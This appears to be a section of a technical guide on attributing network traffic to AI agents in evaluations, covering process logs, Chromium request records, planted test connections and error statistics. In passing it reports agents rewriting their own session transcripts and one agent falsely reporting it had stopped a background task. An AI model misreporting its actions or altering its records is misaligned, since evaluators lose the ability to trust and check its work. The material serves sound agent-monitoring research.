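Wong and Chen also grade the evidence behind each finding.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A system-call record identifies the process, and the record marks the link as causal |
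| B | A polling record identifies the process, and the record marks the link as causal |
| C | The events happened in the same session, or the record marks the link as non-causal |
| D | ExecWeave inferred the link, for example by matching a command |
| U | The evidence is missing or fits none of these grades |

A finding gets the lowest grade among the links it depends on. Suppose a system-call record shows that curl contacted the ferry company (grade A), but ExecWeave matched curl to the agent's command by name (grade D). The finding that the agent's command contacted the company then gets a D. The grades describe the type of evidence, not how harmful the behaviour was. They also aren't measured accuracies, so findings graded D could still be right nearly every time.

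Wong and Chen tested the matching rule on artificial event records for which they knew the right answer. When several processes fitted a command, ExecWeave made no link, as intended. A version that had to choose the process nearest in time produced false links.

In another test, Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record as a negative control, leaving one unrelated process that matched the command. ExecWeave found a single candidate and could link the command to the wrong process, which they call false uniqueness. A much simpler rule, which links a command when only one process has the right program path, did as well as the full matcher on all the artificial records. The tests therefore confirm how the full matcher behaves, but don't show that its extra matching methods improve accuracy.

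### Abstaining or choosing

How much abstaining helps depends on how complete the process record is. Suppose the agent runs 10,000 brief curl commands, and 4% of the time another program starts a compatible curl process within the search window. Assume the recorder always records that other process. With two candidates, a rule that must choose picks the right one half the time. The table compares a polling recorder that records 40% of the agent's commands with an event recorder that records 99%.

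| Recorder and rule | Right links | Wrong links | No link | Wrong share of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling, abstains | 3,840 | 240 | 5,920 | 5.9% |
| Polling, always chooses | 3,920 | 320 | 5,760 | 7.5% |
| Events, abstains | 9,504 | 4 | 492 | 0.04% |
| Events, always chooses | 9,702 | 202 | 96 | 2.0% |

With polling, most wrong links come from false uniqueness, which abstention can't prevent. With the event recorder, abstention removes nearly all the wrong links but also discards 198 correct ones. It therefore makes sense to improve the recorder before refining the matching rule. These figures depend on the assumed 4%, which would be lower for a rarely used program and higher on a machine where several agents work at once.

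Whether those 198 links are worth the extra errors depends on how the evaluator will use the result. If a right link is worth one unit and a wrong link costs L units, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

L/(1 + L).

If wrongly accusing an agent of contacting a forbidden host is nine times as bad as leaving the connection unattributed, the evaluator should be at least 90% sure before attributing it to the agent. When two candidates are equally plausible, each is at most 50% likely. An investigator who only wants leads to follow up can accept much weaker links, as long as the report calls them leads.

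If the evaluator can't attribute a connection to a single process, the agent may still have opened it, so unattributed connections should stay in the results as a separate group. It also helps to record which processes were candidates, not just that there were several. For example, if two curl processes match the agent's command and both descend from its command tool, the evaluator can't tell which tool call opened the connection, but can tell that one of the agent's commands did, which is enough for many evaluations.

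## Separating requests made inside one browser

Even a complete process log can't separate an agent's page visits from Chromium's own update checks, because both come from one shared process.

Chromium's developer guide *Life of a URLRequest* describes how the browser handles network requests. Chromium runs each page in a child process, and most child processes have no network access. When a page needs an image, its process requests it through a part of the browser called the network service. The network service checks its cache, then looks for an open connection to the right server, and opens a new connection only if it finds none. Extensions and the browser's own features use the same service.

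According to Chromium's *Network Service*, the network service runs in its own process on most platforms but inside the main browser process on Android. The developers meant it to contain no code specific to features such as Safe Browsing or extensions. If it crashes, the browser restarts it in a new process, so its process ID can change during a run even if the agent and the page have done nothing new.

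The evaluator therefore needs records of individual requests, such as those for a page, an image or an updated list.

### Request events from the developer tools

Chromium has a developer-tools protocol that lets another program control the browser and receive a message, called an event, about each request. According to the published definitions (Chromium, 2017), the event for a new request contains the request's address, the time, the frame that made it (the page or another page embedded in it) and its initiator, which is usually the page's HTML or a script. A recorder attaches to each tab separately, so it can also record which tab each event came from.

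Initiators let the evaluator trace a request back to the page visit. Suppose Chromium contacts adfirm.example, the advertising company from the earlier comparison of runs:

1. The request's initiator is a script called auction.js.
2. The event for auction.js gives another script, tags.js, as its initiator.
3. The event for tags.js gives the HTML of the ferry company's page.
4. The event for that page shows the navigation, which matches the agent's tool call.

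This chain shows that the page led to the advertising company and that the agent didn't name it. The chain can break, though, because Chromium records which functions led to a script's request only if the recorder has also turned on the protocol's debugging features, and some requests have only "other" as their initiator. If a script makes its requests through a shared library, the evaluator has to look further down the list of functions to find the script responsible.

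The response event gives the server's address and port, a connection identifier, and whether the browser reused an existing connection. It doesn't include the source port, but the evaluator can match the first request on a connection to the packet capture by server address and time, then assign later requests with the same identifier to that connection. If a page request reuses a connection that the browser opened earlier for another page, the capture shows no new connection at the time of the visit.

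Some request events produce no network traffic. The browser may have the file in its disk cache or may have prefetched it, meaning it downloaded the file early in case a page needed it. With prefetching, a connection in minute 4 can belong to a page that the agent opens in minute 5 or never opens. Browsers also sometimes connect to a server in advance without sending a request, which leaves a connection in the capture but no request event.

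Recorders also commonly miss requests made by service workers, which are scripts that websites install in the browser. A service worker runs outside the page, can answer the page's requests from stored files, and can make its own requests, sometimes after the tab has closed. To capture the worker's own requests, the recorder has to attach to the worker as well as the tab. The worker's request events have an empty loader ID, the field that otherwise links a request to a particular page load. When a worker answers a page's request, the response event can show whether the answer came from storage or the network.

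Chromium doesn't always send the extra event that carries details from the network service, according to React Native's copy of the protocol reference. A request and its redirects also share one identifier, so a count of identifiers can be lower than the number of requests a proxy records. The largest gap is that these events describe only the activity of pages and workers. Safe Browsing updates, extension updates and usage reports don't belong to any tab, so a recorder attached only to tabs misses them.

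### The browser's network log

Chromium can also log its network service's activity, including requests that don't come from a tab. The evaluator can turn on this log with a command-line option when starting the browser, so that it covers start-up traffic too.

The Chromium source file *url_request_netlog_params.cc* (2012) determines what the log contains about each request. In version 140 (2025), this includes the address, the origin that initiated the request (roughly, the site or extension), and whether the request was for a main page, an embedded frame or something else. If no site or extension initiated the request, the log contains "not an origin". This normally happens both when a browser service makes a request and when the agent opens a page by its address, but the log labels the page request "main frame" and the service request "other".

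Unlike a packet capture, the log also records a number that identifies the request's traffic annotation, its label in Chromium's source code. The number is a hash of the annotation's name, so the evaluator can decode it by hashing the annotation names in the source code for the same browser version and looking for a match. If the match is safe_browsing_chunk_backup_request, the request was a routine update of the Safe Browsing list.

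When several components ask for the same thing, such as the device's location, Chromium may merge their requests and keep only one of these labels, so the log can omit some of the causes. The project also doesn't enforce annotations on code that it compiles only for macOS. Page resources generally share one broad label, so the labels separate browser features much better than they separate the scripts on a page.

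Name lookups are easier to trace in this log than in a packet capture. Chromium records the identifier of whatever created each lookup, where there is one, so the evaluator can connect a DNS query to the request that triggered it. The log also normally includes the source port of each new TCP connection, so the evaluator can match log entries to the capture much more reliably than developer-tools events.

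The log records the site at the top of the tab but doesn't identify the tab itself, so two tabs open on the same newspaper look alike. It also covers only Chromium's own network service, so it misses helper programs that run as separate processes, such as an updater. The evaluator should record both the log and the developer-tools events, then match them by address and time.

### Extension identifiers and decrypted requests

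A Chrome extension's background code has an origin that consists of "chrome-extension://" followed by the extension's identifier. Many of the extension's requests include this origin in a header, so anyone who can read the decrypted request can tell which extension sent it. But browsers don't add an origin header to every request, and a simple download may lack one.

A decrypting proxy can read these headers, but it replaces the connections that the browser would have made. Chromium and Firefox can instead save their TLS session keys to a file, and a program such as Wireshark can use the keys to decrypt an ordinary packet capture afterwards. The browser still connects to the real servers with their real certificates, and there is no need to block QUIC. The keys can also decrypt passwords and cookies, so the file should be stored where the agent can't read it.

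Both methods separate the requests on a shared connection, but neither identifies the tab or script that made them. The referrer header often gives the requesting page's address, although a site can shorten or remove it.

| Record | What it can separate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-tools events | Tabs, frames and the scripts behind requests | Browser services, and workers that the recorder hasn't attached to |
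| Network log | Browser features, and pages on different sites | Tabs on the same site, individual scripts and separate helper programs |
| Extension origin | Requests from an extension's background code | Scripts that the extension inserts into pages |
| Decrypting proxy | Individual requests on a shared connection | Tabs, initiators and programs that reject its certificate |
| Exported session keys | Individual requests, without changing the connections | Tabs, initiators and programs that don't export their keys |

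### Marking the requests that pages make

*Not only E.T. Phones Home* (Pegioudis, Papadogiannakis and colleagues, 2023) combines two of these records to separate websites' traffic from traffic that mobile browsers generate themselves. Its system, Panoptes, uses the developer-tools protocol to intercept each request a website makes and add a header to it. A decrypting proxy then checks for the header. If it is present, the proxy stores the request as website traffic, removes the header and forwards the request. If it is missing, the proxy stores the request as "native", meaning that the browser app made it.

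The researchers tested 15 browsers on an Android tablet, including Chrome, Edge, Opera, Brave, Samsung's browser, DuckDuckGo, Yandex, QQ and UC International. They left out Firefox because it uses different automation protocols. For UC International, they modified an internal function to add the header. Each browser visited 500 popular sites and 500 sites on sensitive subjects such as health and religion. Panoptes opened the sites by command instead of typing their addresses, which avoided autocomplete requests.

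In five browsers, native requests made up more than a third of the total, according to the paper's text. The highest figures were 0.38 for Edge and 0.39 for Yandex. But a caption in the paper gives these figures as the ratio of native requests to website requests, which would make 0.39 about 28% of the total. Either way, a process log would have shown the same process name for the page visits and for a large amount of traffic that no website requested.

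Some native requests are triggered connections rather than background ones, because they wouldn't have occurred without a page visit. For every page visited, Yandex sent the full address to one of its servers, and QQ also reported full addresses. Edge sent each visited domain to a Bing service, and Opera sent it to its anti-phishing service. Pegioudis and colleagues also left each browser idle for ten minutes, which is a better way to find its background connections. Most browsers sent a burst of requests in the first minute and then far fewer, while Opera kept sending them at a steady rate because its start page contained a news feed.

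UC International instead reported full addresses through a script it inserted into every page. A method that labels everything a page requests as website traffic would include these reports, even though the browser's maker wrote the script.

Panoptes can also make the opposite error and count a website's request as native, because it treats every request without a header as native. In a crawl with 40,000 website requests, failing to mark 2% of them would add 800 to the browser's count. In Kiwi, another of the browsers, about 39% of the domains that received native requests belonged to advertising or analytics companies. Many of these were advertising exchanges, which web pages also contact. Kiwi may have contacted them itself, but some of the requests could have come from web pages and missed the header. The paper gives no error rate for the marking, so an evaluator who copies the method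 should first test it on a page whose requests are all known, including some from a service worker.

Pegioudis and colleagues describe their findings about leaked data as lower bounds because some apps refuse connections through a proxy. Like Leith, they blocked QUIC.

### Agents that control the browser by command

Many agents control the browser through an automation interface such as the developer-tools protocol, which makes their requests the easiest to trace. When the harness tells a tab to open an address, the browser's reply includes a loader ID, and the request events for that page load contain the same ID. The evaluator can therefore match the requests to the command exactly, even if another tab opens the same page in the same second.

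An embedded frame has its own loader ID, so the evaluator also needs a record of which frame contains which. Clicks are harder to trace because the click command returns no loader ID. If the agent clicks a link and a navigation starts in the same tab a tenth of a second later, the evaluator has to match the two by time, tab and the link's address. A page that refreshes itself every minute could occasionally produce a false match.

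The evaluator's recorder can usually attach to the browser alongside the harness. It should start before the agent's first command and attach to new tabs and workers automatically. Otherwise, it will miss the first requests from a pop-up window, which often show why the window opened.

### Agents that use the screen, mouse and keyboard

An agent that works from screenshots sends no commands to the browser. The harness's log might contain a click at a point on the screen, which the browser receives like a click from a person. The evaluator has to match the click to a navigation by time, then check the screenshot to see what was at that point.

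Request events have an optional field that indicates whether a user's action started the request. This can help distinguish a request caused by a click from one caused by a page reloading itself, but it can't distinguish the agent's clicks from a person's. If a person is also using the machine, only the harness's log can show which clicks were the agent's.

Typing also triggers autocomplete requests. These come from the browser rather than a page, so the network log is more useful here than the tab's events. If the agent types "ferry", stops for four seconds while the model responds, and then deletes the word, the log may contain several requests for search suggestions without any page visit. These requests are not searches that the agent made, although the text did leave the machine.

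### Assistants inside the browser

The traffic of an assistant inside the browser is harder to separate from that of the pages it reads, because both go through the same network service. *Big Help or Big Brother?* examined ten assistants installed as Chrome extensions. The researchers tested each one on 20 websites, half public, such as a news site, and half private, such as a health portal. In each test, they opened a page, asked the assistant to summarise it and asked a follow-up question, while a decrypting proxy recorded the traffic. They identified requests from an extension's background code by the extension's origin in the request header.

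Nine of the ten assistants sent the user's question to their own companies' servers, which passed it on to a language model. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, contacted chatgpt.com directly from the browser. Searching the traffic for well-known model providers would therefore miss most of these assistants.

Two of the assistants, Sider and Copilot, automatically started a response when the user searched on Google, so a request to an assistant's server is weak evidence that the user asked the assistant for anything. The contents of the requests are more informative. According to the audit, an assistant called Harpa collected the full page content on all 20 sites. Another, Merlin, also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a tax website.

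The extension's origin doesn't identify all of its traffic. MaxAI's background code sent reports to the analytics company Mixpanel at api.mixpanel.com. MaxAI also inserted a Mixpanel script into the pages the user visited, and that script's requests to api-js.mixpanel.com appear to come from the website. To find such requests, an evaluator can load the same pages with and without the extension, or use each request's initiator to trace it to the inserted script.

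Perplexity's assistant sent the page's address to its own server, which fetched the page, so this second visit didn't appear in the local traffic.

The audit covered extensions, but an assistant built into the browser may leave different records. If the assistant is a web page in a side panel, it should have its own frame. If it is part of the browser's code, its requests may have no tab or extension origin, only an annotation number in the network log. A company that adds private code to Chromium may not publish the names of its annotations, so the evaluator couldn't decode the number. The best evidence may then be the assistant's own session record, along with control runs in which the assistant is open but has no task.

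### One article and sixty requests

Suppose Chromium has been open since morning, and the ferry agent then uses an automation command to open a newspaper article. Over the next few seconds, Chromium sends 60 requests over 19 new connections. None of the responses come from a cache, and Chromium opens only one connection to each server. The evaluator sorts the requests using the developer-tools events and the network log.

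| Group | Requests | New connections | Main evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article | 1 | 1 | Its loader ID matches the agent's command | Direct |
| Images, fonts, styles and scripts | 34 | 4 | Initiators lead back to the article's HTML | Triggered |
| Advertising calls | 22 | 11 | Initiators lead back to an advertising script | Triggered |
| Safe Browsing lookup for the article | 1 | 1 | The annotation, and no tab | Triggered |
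| Extension update | 2 | 2 | The annotation, no tab, and a timer that was due | Background |

The 34 page resources need only four new connections because 18 of them come from the newspaper's own server, over the connection already opened for the article. That connection counts as direct, but the agent chose only the first of its 19 requests. Counting requests is therefore better for measuring what the agent chose, and counting connections is better for comparing results with a packet capture.

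The Safe Browsing lookup might not go to a Google address, because the browser sends some requests to Google through another company's proxy. Chromium's annotations have a separate category for these requests, but an evaluator who had only the packet capture might mistake such a lookup for one of the advertising calls.

The number of requests that count as the agent's depends on the definition.

| Definition | Requests | Connections |
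|---|---|---|
| The agent named the address | 1 | 1 |
| The agent's tab made the request | 57 | 16 |
| The request wouldn't have occurred without the visit | 58 | 17 |
| The browser's network process sent the request | 60 | 19 |

If we attribute requests by process lineage, none of the 60 count as the agent's, because Chromium was already running and so doesn't descend from the harness. If the agent had started Chromium itself, all 60 would count.

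The first definition suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent chose to visit a forbidden site. A privacy auditor needs the third to find out which companies learned of the visit. The last definition mostly measures how much the browser does.

### Automation settings that turn off background services

Automation tools often start the browser with some of its services turned off, because updates and reports can interfere with tests. *Edge Flags for Tooling* lists settings that turn off phishing detection, default apps and extensions, including a separate setting for certain built-in extensions that the general one leaves on. Another common setting, --disable-background-networking, turns off several services, including extension updates, Safe Browsing and usage reports. Playwright and Puppeteer, two widely used automation libraries, have both included it in their defaults.

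In the newspaper example, these settings would probably leave 57 requests and 16 connections. They would remove the extension update, but also the Safe Browsing lookup, which the visit triggers in an ordinary browser.

Whether that matters depends on the agent. If a product always starts its own browser with these settings, the quieter browser is typical for that product, and an evaluator who turned the services back on would study a different setup. If the agent uses an employee's everyday browser, the services should stay on.

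If the harness starts Chromium with these settings in the task runs but the evaluator opens it by hand for the controls, the task will seem to have prevented update checks and reports. The browser's command line in the process log shows which settings each run used.

A setting on the command line may have no effect, because Chromium ignores settings it no longer supports. Tools can keep passing a setting for years after the browser's developers have removed it. Starting the exact browser version with the exact command line, leaving it idle, and recording its connections shows which background connections remain.

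## Testing an attribution procedure and combining its evidence

A procedure can attribute nearly every connection on a machine and still be wrong about many of them. *zeek-osquery* matched nearly all TCP connections to a process, but it monitored ordinary office computers, so there was no list of the correct processes to check against. The evaluation did show some signs of error. Programs known never to use the network were among the candidates for 0.18% of the attributed flows. *zeek-osquery* also attributed traffic from Windows virtual machines to the virtualisation program, because its recorder ran only on the host.

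Li and colleagues refined the action labels in their ANT dataset until a spot check of 2,000 samples found no substantial errors. This is a reasonable way to test whether a label describes what the agent was doing, but it can't show whether that action produced the packets labeled with it.

To measure an attribution procedure's accuracy, the evaluator needs some connections whose causes they already know. They can make such connections on purpose during a run, apply the procedure as usual, and compare its answers with the known causes.

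### Planting connections

Each planted connection should go to a server the tester owns, under a host name that appears nowhere else. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) used a similar method to find who watches the public logs of new website certificates. The researchers created random 12-character names, gave each its own IPv6 address, and published the names only through those logs. They then monitored lookups of the names and connections to the addresses.

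To avoid such visitors, a tester can use one wildcard certificate, which covers all the planted names without listing them. Getting a public certificate for each name would publish the name. The tester can also put a secret string in each web address and ignore requests without it. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) used such strings to separate the visits of three paid bot services from everyone else's.

Using each name only once helps explain late visits. *Watching the Watchers* (2020) sent out single-use random values to detect surveillance, because any later appearance of a value could be matched to the one time it was sent. Likewise, if a security scanner fetches a planted address an hour after the run, the name identifies the connection from which the scanner got the address.

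The plants should include the cases most likely to cause mistakes:

- The agent runs curl to download a small file.
- A scheduled job outside the harness runs curl within the same half-second, to a different planted name.
- One of the agent's commands opens a connection and closes it within 20 milliseconds.
- The agent asks a service that is already running to make the download, such as BITS on Windows, or Docker with an image store on the tester's server.

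Without the scheduled job, a procedure that attributed everything to the agent would get a perfect score. The test should also delete the true process from the record for some planted connections, as in ExecWeave's negative control. A web page that loads a script from a second planted name would test the browser records.

A real model may refuse an odd download or use a different tool. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the operating-system protections of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and in some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued the harness's own tool calls. Such a script also suits tests with planted connections, because the harness starts its commands as usual and the tester knows exactly when each request was made. A few runs with a real model are still necessary, since models often combine commands in ways a script doesn't.

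The planting program should save its process number, start time and source port, and the server should log each arrival. The tester has to allow for delays and clock differences when matching the two logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which traces agents by planting markers in text they read, allows for them by searching a window on both sides of the expected time. Whoever does the attribution shouldn't have the list of planted connections or be able to recognise them by name.

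### Precision, recall and abstention

Each attribution of a planted connection is correct, wrong or withheld. Suppose the tester plants 30 connections of each kind on the ferry machine and gets these results.

| Planted connection | Attributed to the agent | Attributed to something else | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's ordinary download | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's very short connection | 21 | 0 | 9 |
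| Agent's request to a shared service | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Unrelated job at the same moment | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Precision is the share of connections attributed to the agent that the agent caused. Recall is the share of the agent's connections that the procedure attributes to it. The abstention rate is the share of all plants for which the procedure gives no answer.

- Precision = 63/65, or 97%
- Recall = 63/90, or 70%
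- Abstention rate = 24/120, or 20%

Reporting results separately for each kind of plant can reveal a weakness that the total hides. *zeek-osquery* attributed most flows overall but only 50.43% of UDP flows, partly because it polled for UDP sockets.

Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. Li and colleagues tested 13 methods of recognising malicious agent runs from the ANT traffic, and all were more than 90% accurate. But only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so calling every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. One method, FlowLens, reached 92.3% but found only four of the 20 malicious runs.

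Precision also depends on the number of background connections. Suppose a real run has 20 connections that the agent caused and 200 that it didn't. At the rates in the table, the procedure would attribute 14 of the 20 to the agent, along with about 13 of the 200, so precision would fall from 97% to about 51%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the tester timed the unrelated jobs to be confusing, and most background connections are easier to recognise.

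Some connections, such as a certificate check that follows a planted download, don't have a clear right answer. A sensible approach is to leave them out of the scoring, as *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) does with processes it can't link to the documented attack. Flagging those processes doesn't change a detector's score.

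### What 30 successes in 30 trials show

The procedure got all 30 ordinary downloads right, but its true success rate could still be well below 100%. The usual normal approximation would give an interval of zero width here, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval avoids this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains its derivation, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for yes-or-no results in small evaluations. For an observed rate p in n trials, the interval is

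[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If every trial succeeds, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 30 trials, that is 30/33.84, so a true rate of about 89% is still compatible with the result. Raising the lower end to 95% takes 73 successes without a failure, and 99% takes 381.

The false-positive rate is also only an estimate. The procedure attributed 2 of the 30 unrelated jobs to the agent, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 21%. In the run with 200 background connections, precision could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 79%, even with recall fixed at 70%. An evaluator who is mainly worried about wrongly attributing connections to the agent should plant more unrelated connections than agent ones.

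The formula assumes independent trials. A single recorder fault can make all thirty planted connections in a run fail, so it is better to spread them over many runs. The interval also applies only to the kind of connection tested. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models respond to a single scenario, likewise notes that its Wilson intervals don't extend to other scenarios.

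### How tests produce false results

Li, Huang and colleagues list nine mistakes that each gave them a false result at least once before they corrected it. Most could easily happen in a test of network attribution.

One mistake was to accept a negative finding without a valid input. They added a forged record to each harness's saved session to test whether the harness would load it. All three ignored the record because it was in the wrong format, and all three loaded it once the format was corrected. Similarly, a tester who plants a connection to a misspelt host name will find no connection in the log and may blame the recorder.

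They also once wrongly assumed that a download had taken place. A test for data left behind afterwards found nothing, but two of the agents had used a fetch tool that refuses internal hosts, so they had downloaded nothing. Checking the server's log prevents this mistake, because it shows which planted connections arrived. A connection that never reached the server shouldn't count as one the procedure missed.

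A tool's report can be wrong too. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. In another experiment, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the process kept running under a new parent. If that process later opened a connection, an evaluator who trusted the session log would rule out the right cause. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore judged results by the state of the container.

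Picking the most recent process is unreliable because the agent's own commands may be newer than the process the tester wants. The recommended alternative is to put a marker in that process's command line and search for it.

The other five mistakes were smaller:

- On Linux, the file that lists a process's environment variables is a snapshot from when its program started, so a tool-call ID added later won't appear in it.
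- A scan after the harness exits misses processes that the harness has already cleaned up.
- Retries created several log entries for one request.
- A search for "kill" matched a tool called activate_skill.
- A hand-counted summary table had an error, which the researchers found by recounting with a script.

### Checking the recorders

A recorder that passes a planted test on Monday can still lose events on Tuesday, so every run needs its own checks. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, recorded how agents change their own memory and settings files. They used five Linux sources: two file-notification systems, the audit system, an eBPF recorder and a system-call capture made with Sysdig. They accepted a run only if it met these conditions:

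- Every required recording contained data.
- The counts of dropped and overflowed events were zero.
- The system-call capture had ended properly.
- At least 95% of the file references in the records could be resolved to a path, and processing had excluded no relevant write.

The 236 ordinary runs in the dataset had no recorded losses and resolved every path. That doesn't show how often the recorders fail, because the dataset could include only runs without losses.

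For network attribution, the closest equivalent of the 95% rule is to require that 95% of captured connections match a process record. But in a run with 200 connections, that allows ten unmatched ones, and one of those could be to the forbidden host. The evaluator should examine the unmatched connections even when the run passes.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their recorders could capture each operation they cared about. They performed four operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions) on each of four kinds of file, and all 16 cases appeared in the combined record. They excluded these cases from the main data because the cases tested only the recorders.

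An evaluator could build a similar set of cases by combining each of four kinds of traffic (TCP, QUIC, other UDP and name lookups) with each of four origins (an agent's command, the harness, the browser and a shared service). One success in each case shows that the recorder can capture that combination, but not how often the recorder misses it. The set could also reveal that an eBPF monitor attached to one process may miss events from its child processes, a problem described in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). To address this, the researchers extended their monitor to follow child processes and Docker commands.

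### Eight connections on the example machine

Suppose the ferry machine runs Linux, and the evaluator puts the harness and the agent's command-line tools in a container on it. The container has its own address (A), while Chromium, the sync client and the system services use the desktop's address (D). The container and desktop share the notes folder, and the agent controls Chromium through commands.

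The evaluator makes seven task runs, seven runs in which a script opens the same pages, and seven with Chromium open on a blank page. The sync client is running in all of them. The table covers eight connections from one task run. The "Runs" column shows how many task, script and blank-page runs contacted each destination.

| Connection | Isolation | Runs | Process record | Link to an agent action | Browser record | Verdict |
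|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | A | 5, 0, 0 | curl | Started by the command tool; same address in the tool call | None | Direct |
| Model provider | A | 7, 0, 0 | Harness | Model call in the session log | None | Harness |
| Ferry page | D | 7, 7, 0 | Chromium | Same address in the tool call | Loader ID matches the command | Direct |
| adfirm.example | D | 7, 6, 0 | Chromium | None | Initiators lead to the ferry page | Triggered |
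| Safe Browsing list | D | 4, 5, 5 | Chromium | None | Timed update, no tab | Background |
| Online storage | D | 7, 7, 7; more data sent in task runs | Sync client | Client read the notes 2 seconds after the agent saved them, then sent data | None | Triggered |
| Search company's server | D | 3, 2, 1 | Chromium | None | Opened in advance, no request sent | Undetermined: triggered or background |
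| Unnamed cloud address, open for 15 ms | A | 2, 0, 0 | Missing | Harness and an agent's script both active | None | Undetermined: direct or harness |

No single method would have produced all these verdicts. The price list's split between task and blank-page runs gives P = 0.01, which fails the test for differences between arms when there are 60 destinations, but the process record and the tool call are enough to attribute the connection. The connection to the model provider passes the same test perfectly, but it belongs to the harness.

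The upload to online storage needs the most evidence because the process record identifies only the sync client, which contacts the same server in every run. The larger uploads show that the task usually adds data, and the record that the client read the notes links this particular connection to the agent's file.

Chromium opened the connection to the search company without sending a request. The agent's page may have triggered the connection, or Chromium may have opened it in advance in case the user searched. The destination appears slightly more often in the task runs, but three runs against one is weak evidence.

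The 15-millisecond connection left no process record. It came from the container, which rules out Chromium and the sync client, but either the harness or the agent's script could have made it. The evaluator can therefore conclude that something in the container contacted that address, but can't determine whether it was the agent.

### When the evidence conflicts

Some conflicts between pieces of evidence disappear once the evaluator separates which process opened a connection from why it was opened. For example, the process record can correctly show that a sync client opened the connection for an upload, while the control runs correctly show that the agent's task caused the upload.

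Other conflicts between logs come from matching errors. Suppose the process log lists source port 51544 under curl, while Chromium's network log lists the same port for a page request at the same moment. The container and the desktop can use the same port number at once, so the evaluator should first check the source address, then the difference between the clocks and whether the port was reused.

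If the conflict remains, it makes sense to prefer a record made when the connection opened over a later inference, and a record the agent can't change over one it can. Li, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when running without permission checks. A kernel record of a command is therefore stronger evidence than a transcript that omits it.

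How much a missing record counts depends on the planted tests. Suppose the evaluator considers it equally likely that the agent did or didn't make a very short connection to a forbidden host, and the log contains no such connection. If the recorder misses a share m of these connections, the chance that the agent made it falls to

m/(1 + m).

If the recorder misses 30%, the chance falls from 50% to 23%. If it misses 1%, the chance falls to about 1%.

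When a language model proposes the verdicts, the evaluator should check that the records the model cites exist. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a tool that rejects any citation to an event, file or line that isn't in the saved records. The tool also requires a concrete path through those records from the agent's actions to the result.

The evaluator should set the rules for resolving conflicts before looking at the task runs, then apply them to the plants as well. If the rules can't resolve a conflict, the connection stays undetermined.

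### Sources with the same blind spot

Two sources that agree don't confirm each other if they would fail in the same way. Suppose two recorders each miss 20% of very short connections. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of those connections. If they read the same table at the same moments, they miss the same 20%, so the second recorder adds nothing.

Planting test connections can show whether two recorders share a weakness. If one recorder misses 9 of 30 short test connections and another misses 8 of the same 30, both would miss about 2.4 of the same connections by chance (9 × 8/30). If both miss the same seven, they probably share a weakness.

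The overlap between records is often obvious from how they are made. A harness's session log, a summary of that log and a language model's reading of it count as one source. Developer-tools events from two tabs both omit connections made by the browser's own services. A packet capture and a process log are much more independent, but neither records a web search run on the model provider's servers.

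### What to report

Other people can check an attribution only if they know how the evaluator made it. The table lists the main details they need, with entries for the ferry machine.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Image and versions | Hash of the machine image; versions of the kernel, harness, model, browser and recorders; the browser's full command line |
| Capture point | The container's and the desktop's interfaces, before address translation |
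| Number and order of runs | Seven of each kind, twenty minutes each, in shuffled order; one task run stopped early and was kept |
| Telemetry settings | All process starts, new connections and name lookups, with no filters; Chromium's tab, worker and network-log records |
| Lost events | Drops in each run, and the number of captured connections without a process record |
| Grouping rule | Registered domain, or exact address where there is no name; chosen before the runs |
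| Definition of agent-caused | Direct connections only, with triggered ones listed separately |
| Undetermined share | 2 of 8, with the possible causes of each |
| Planted connections | Correct, wrong and withheld attributions for each kind, with intervals |

Chen and colleagues saved much of the first item automatically. Each run includes the kernel and tool versions, the state of the clock, the account the agent ran under, and hashes of the recording programs, so an evaluator can notice if a recorder was updated halfway through a series.

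The definition of "agent-caused" can change the main result more than any technical setting. Under the definition in the table, the agent certainly caused two of the eight connections and possibly a third, the 15-millisecond one. If triggered connections also count, the total is four to six.
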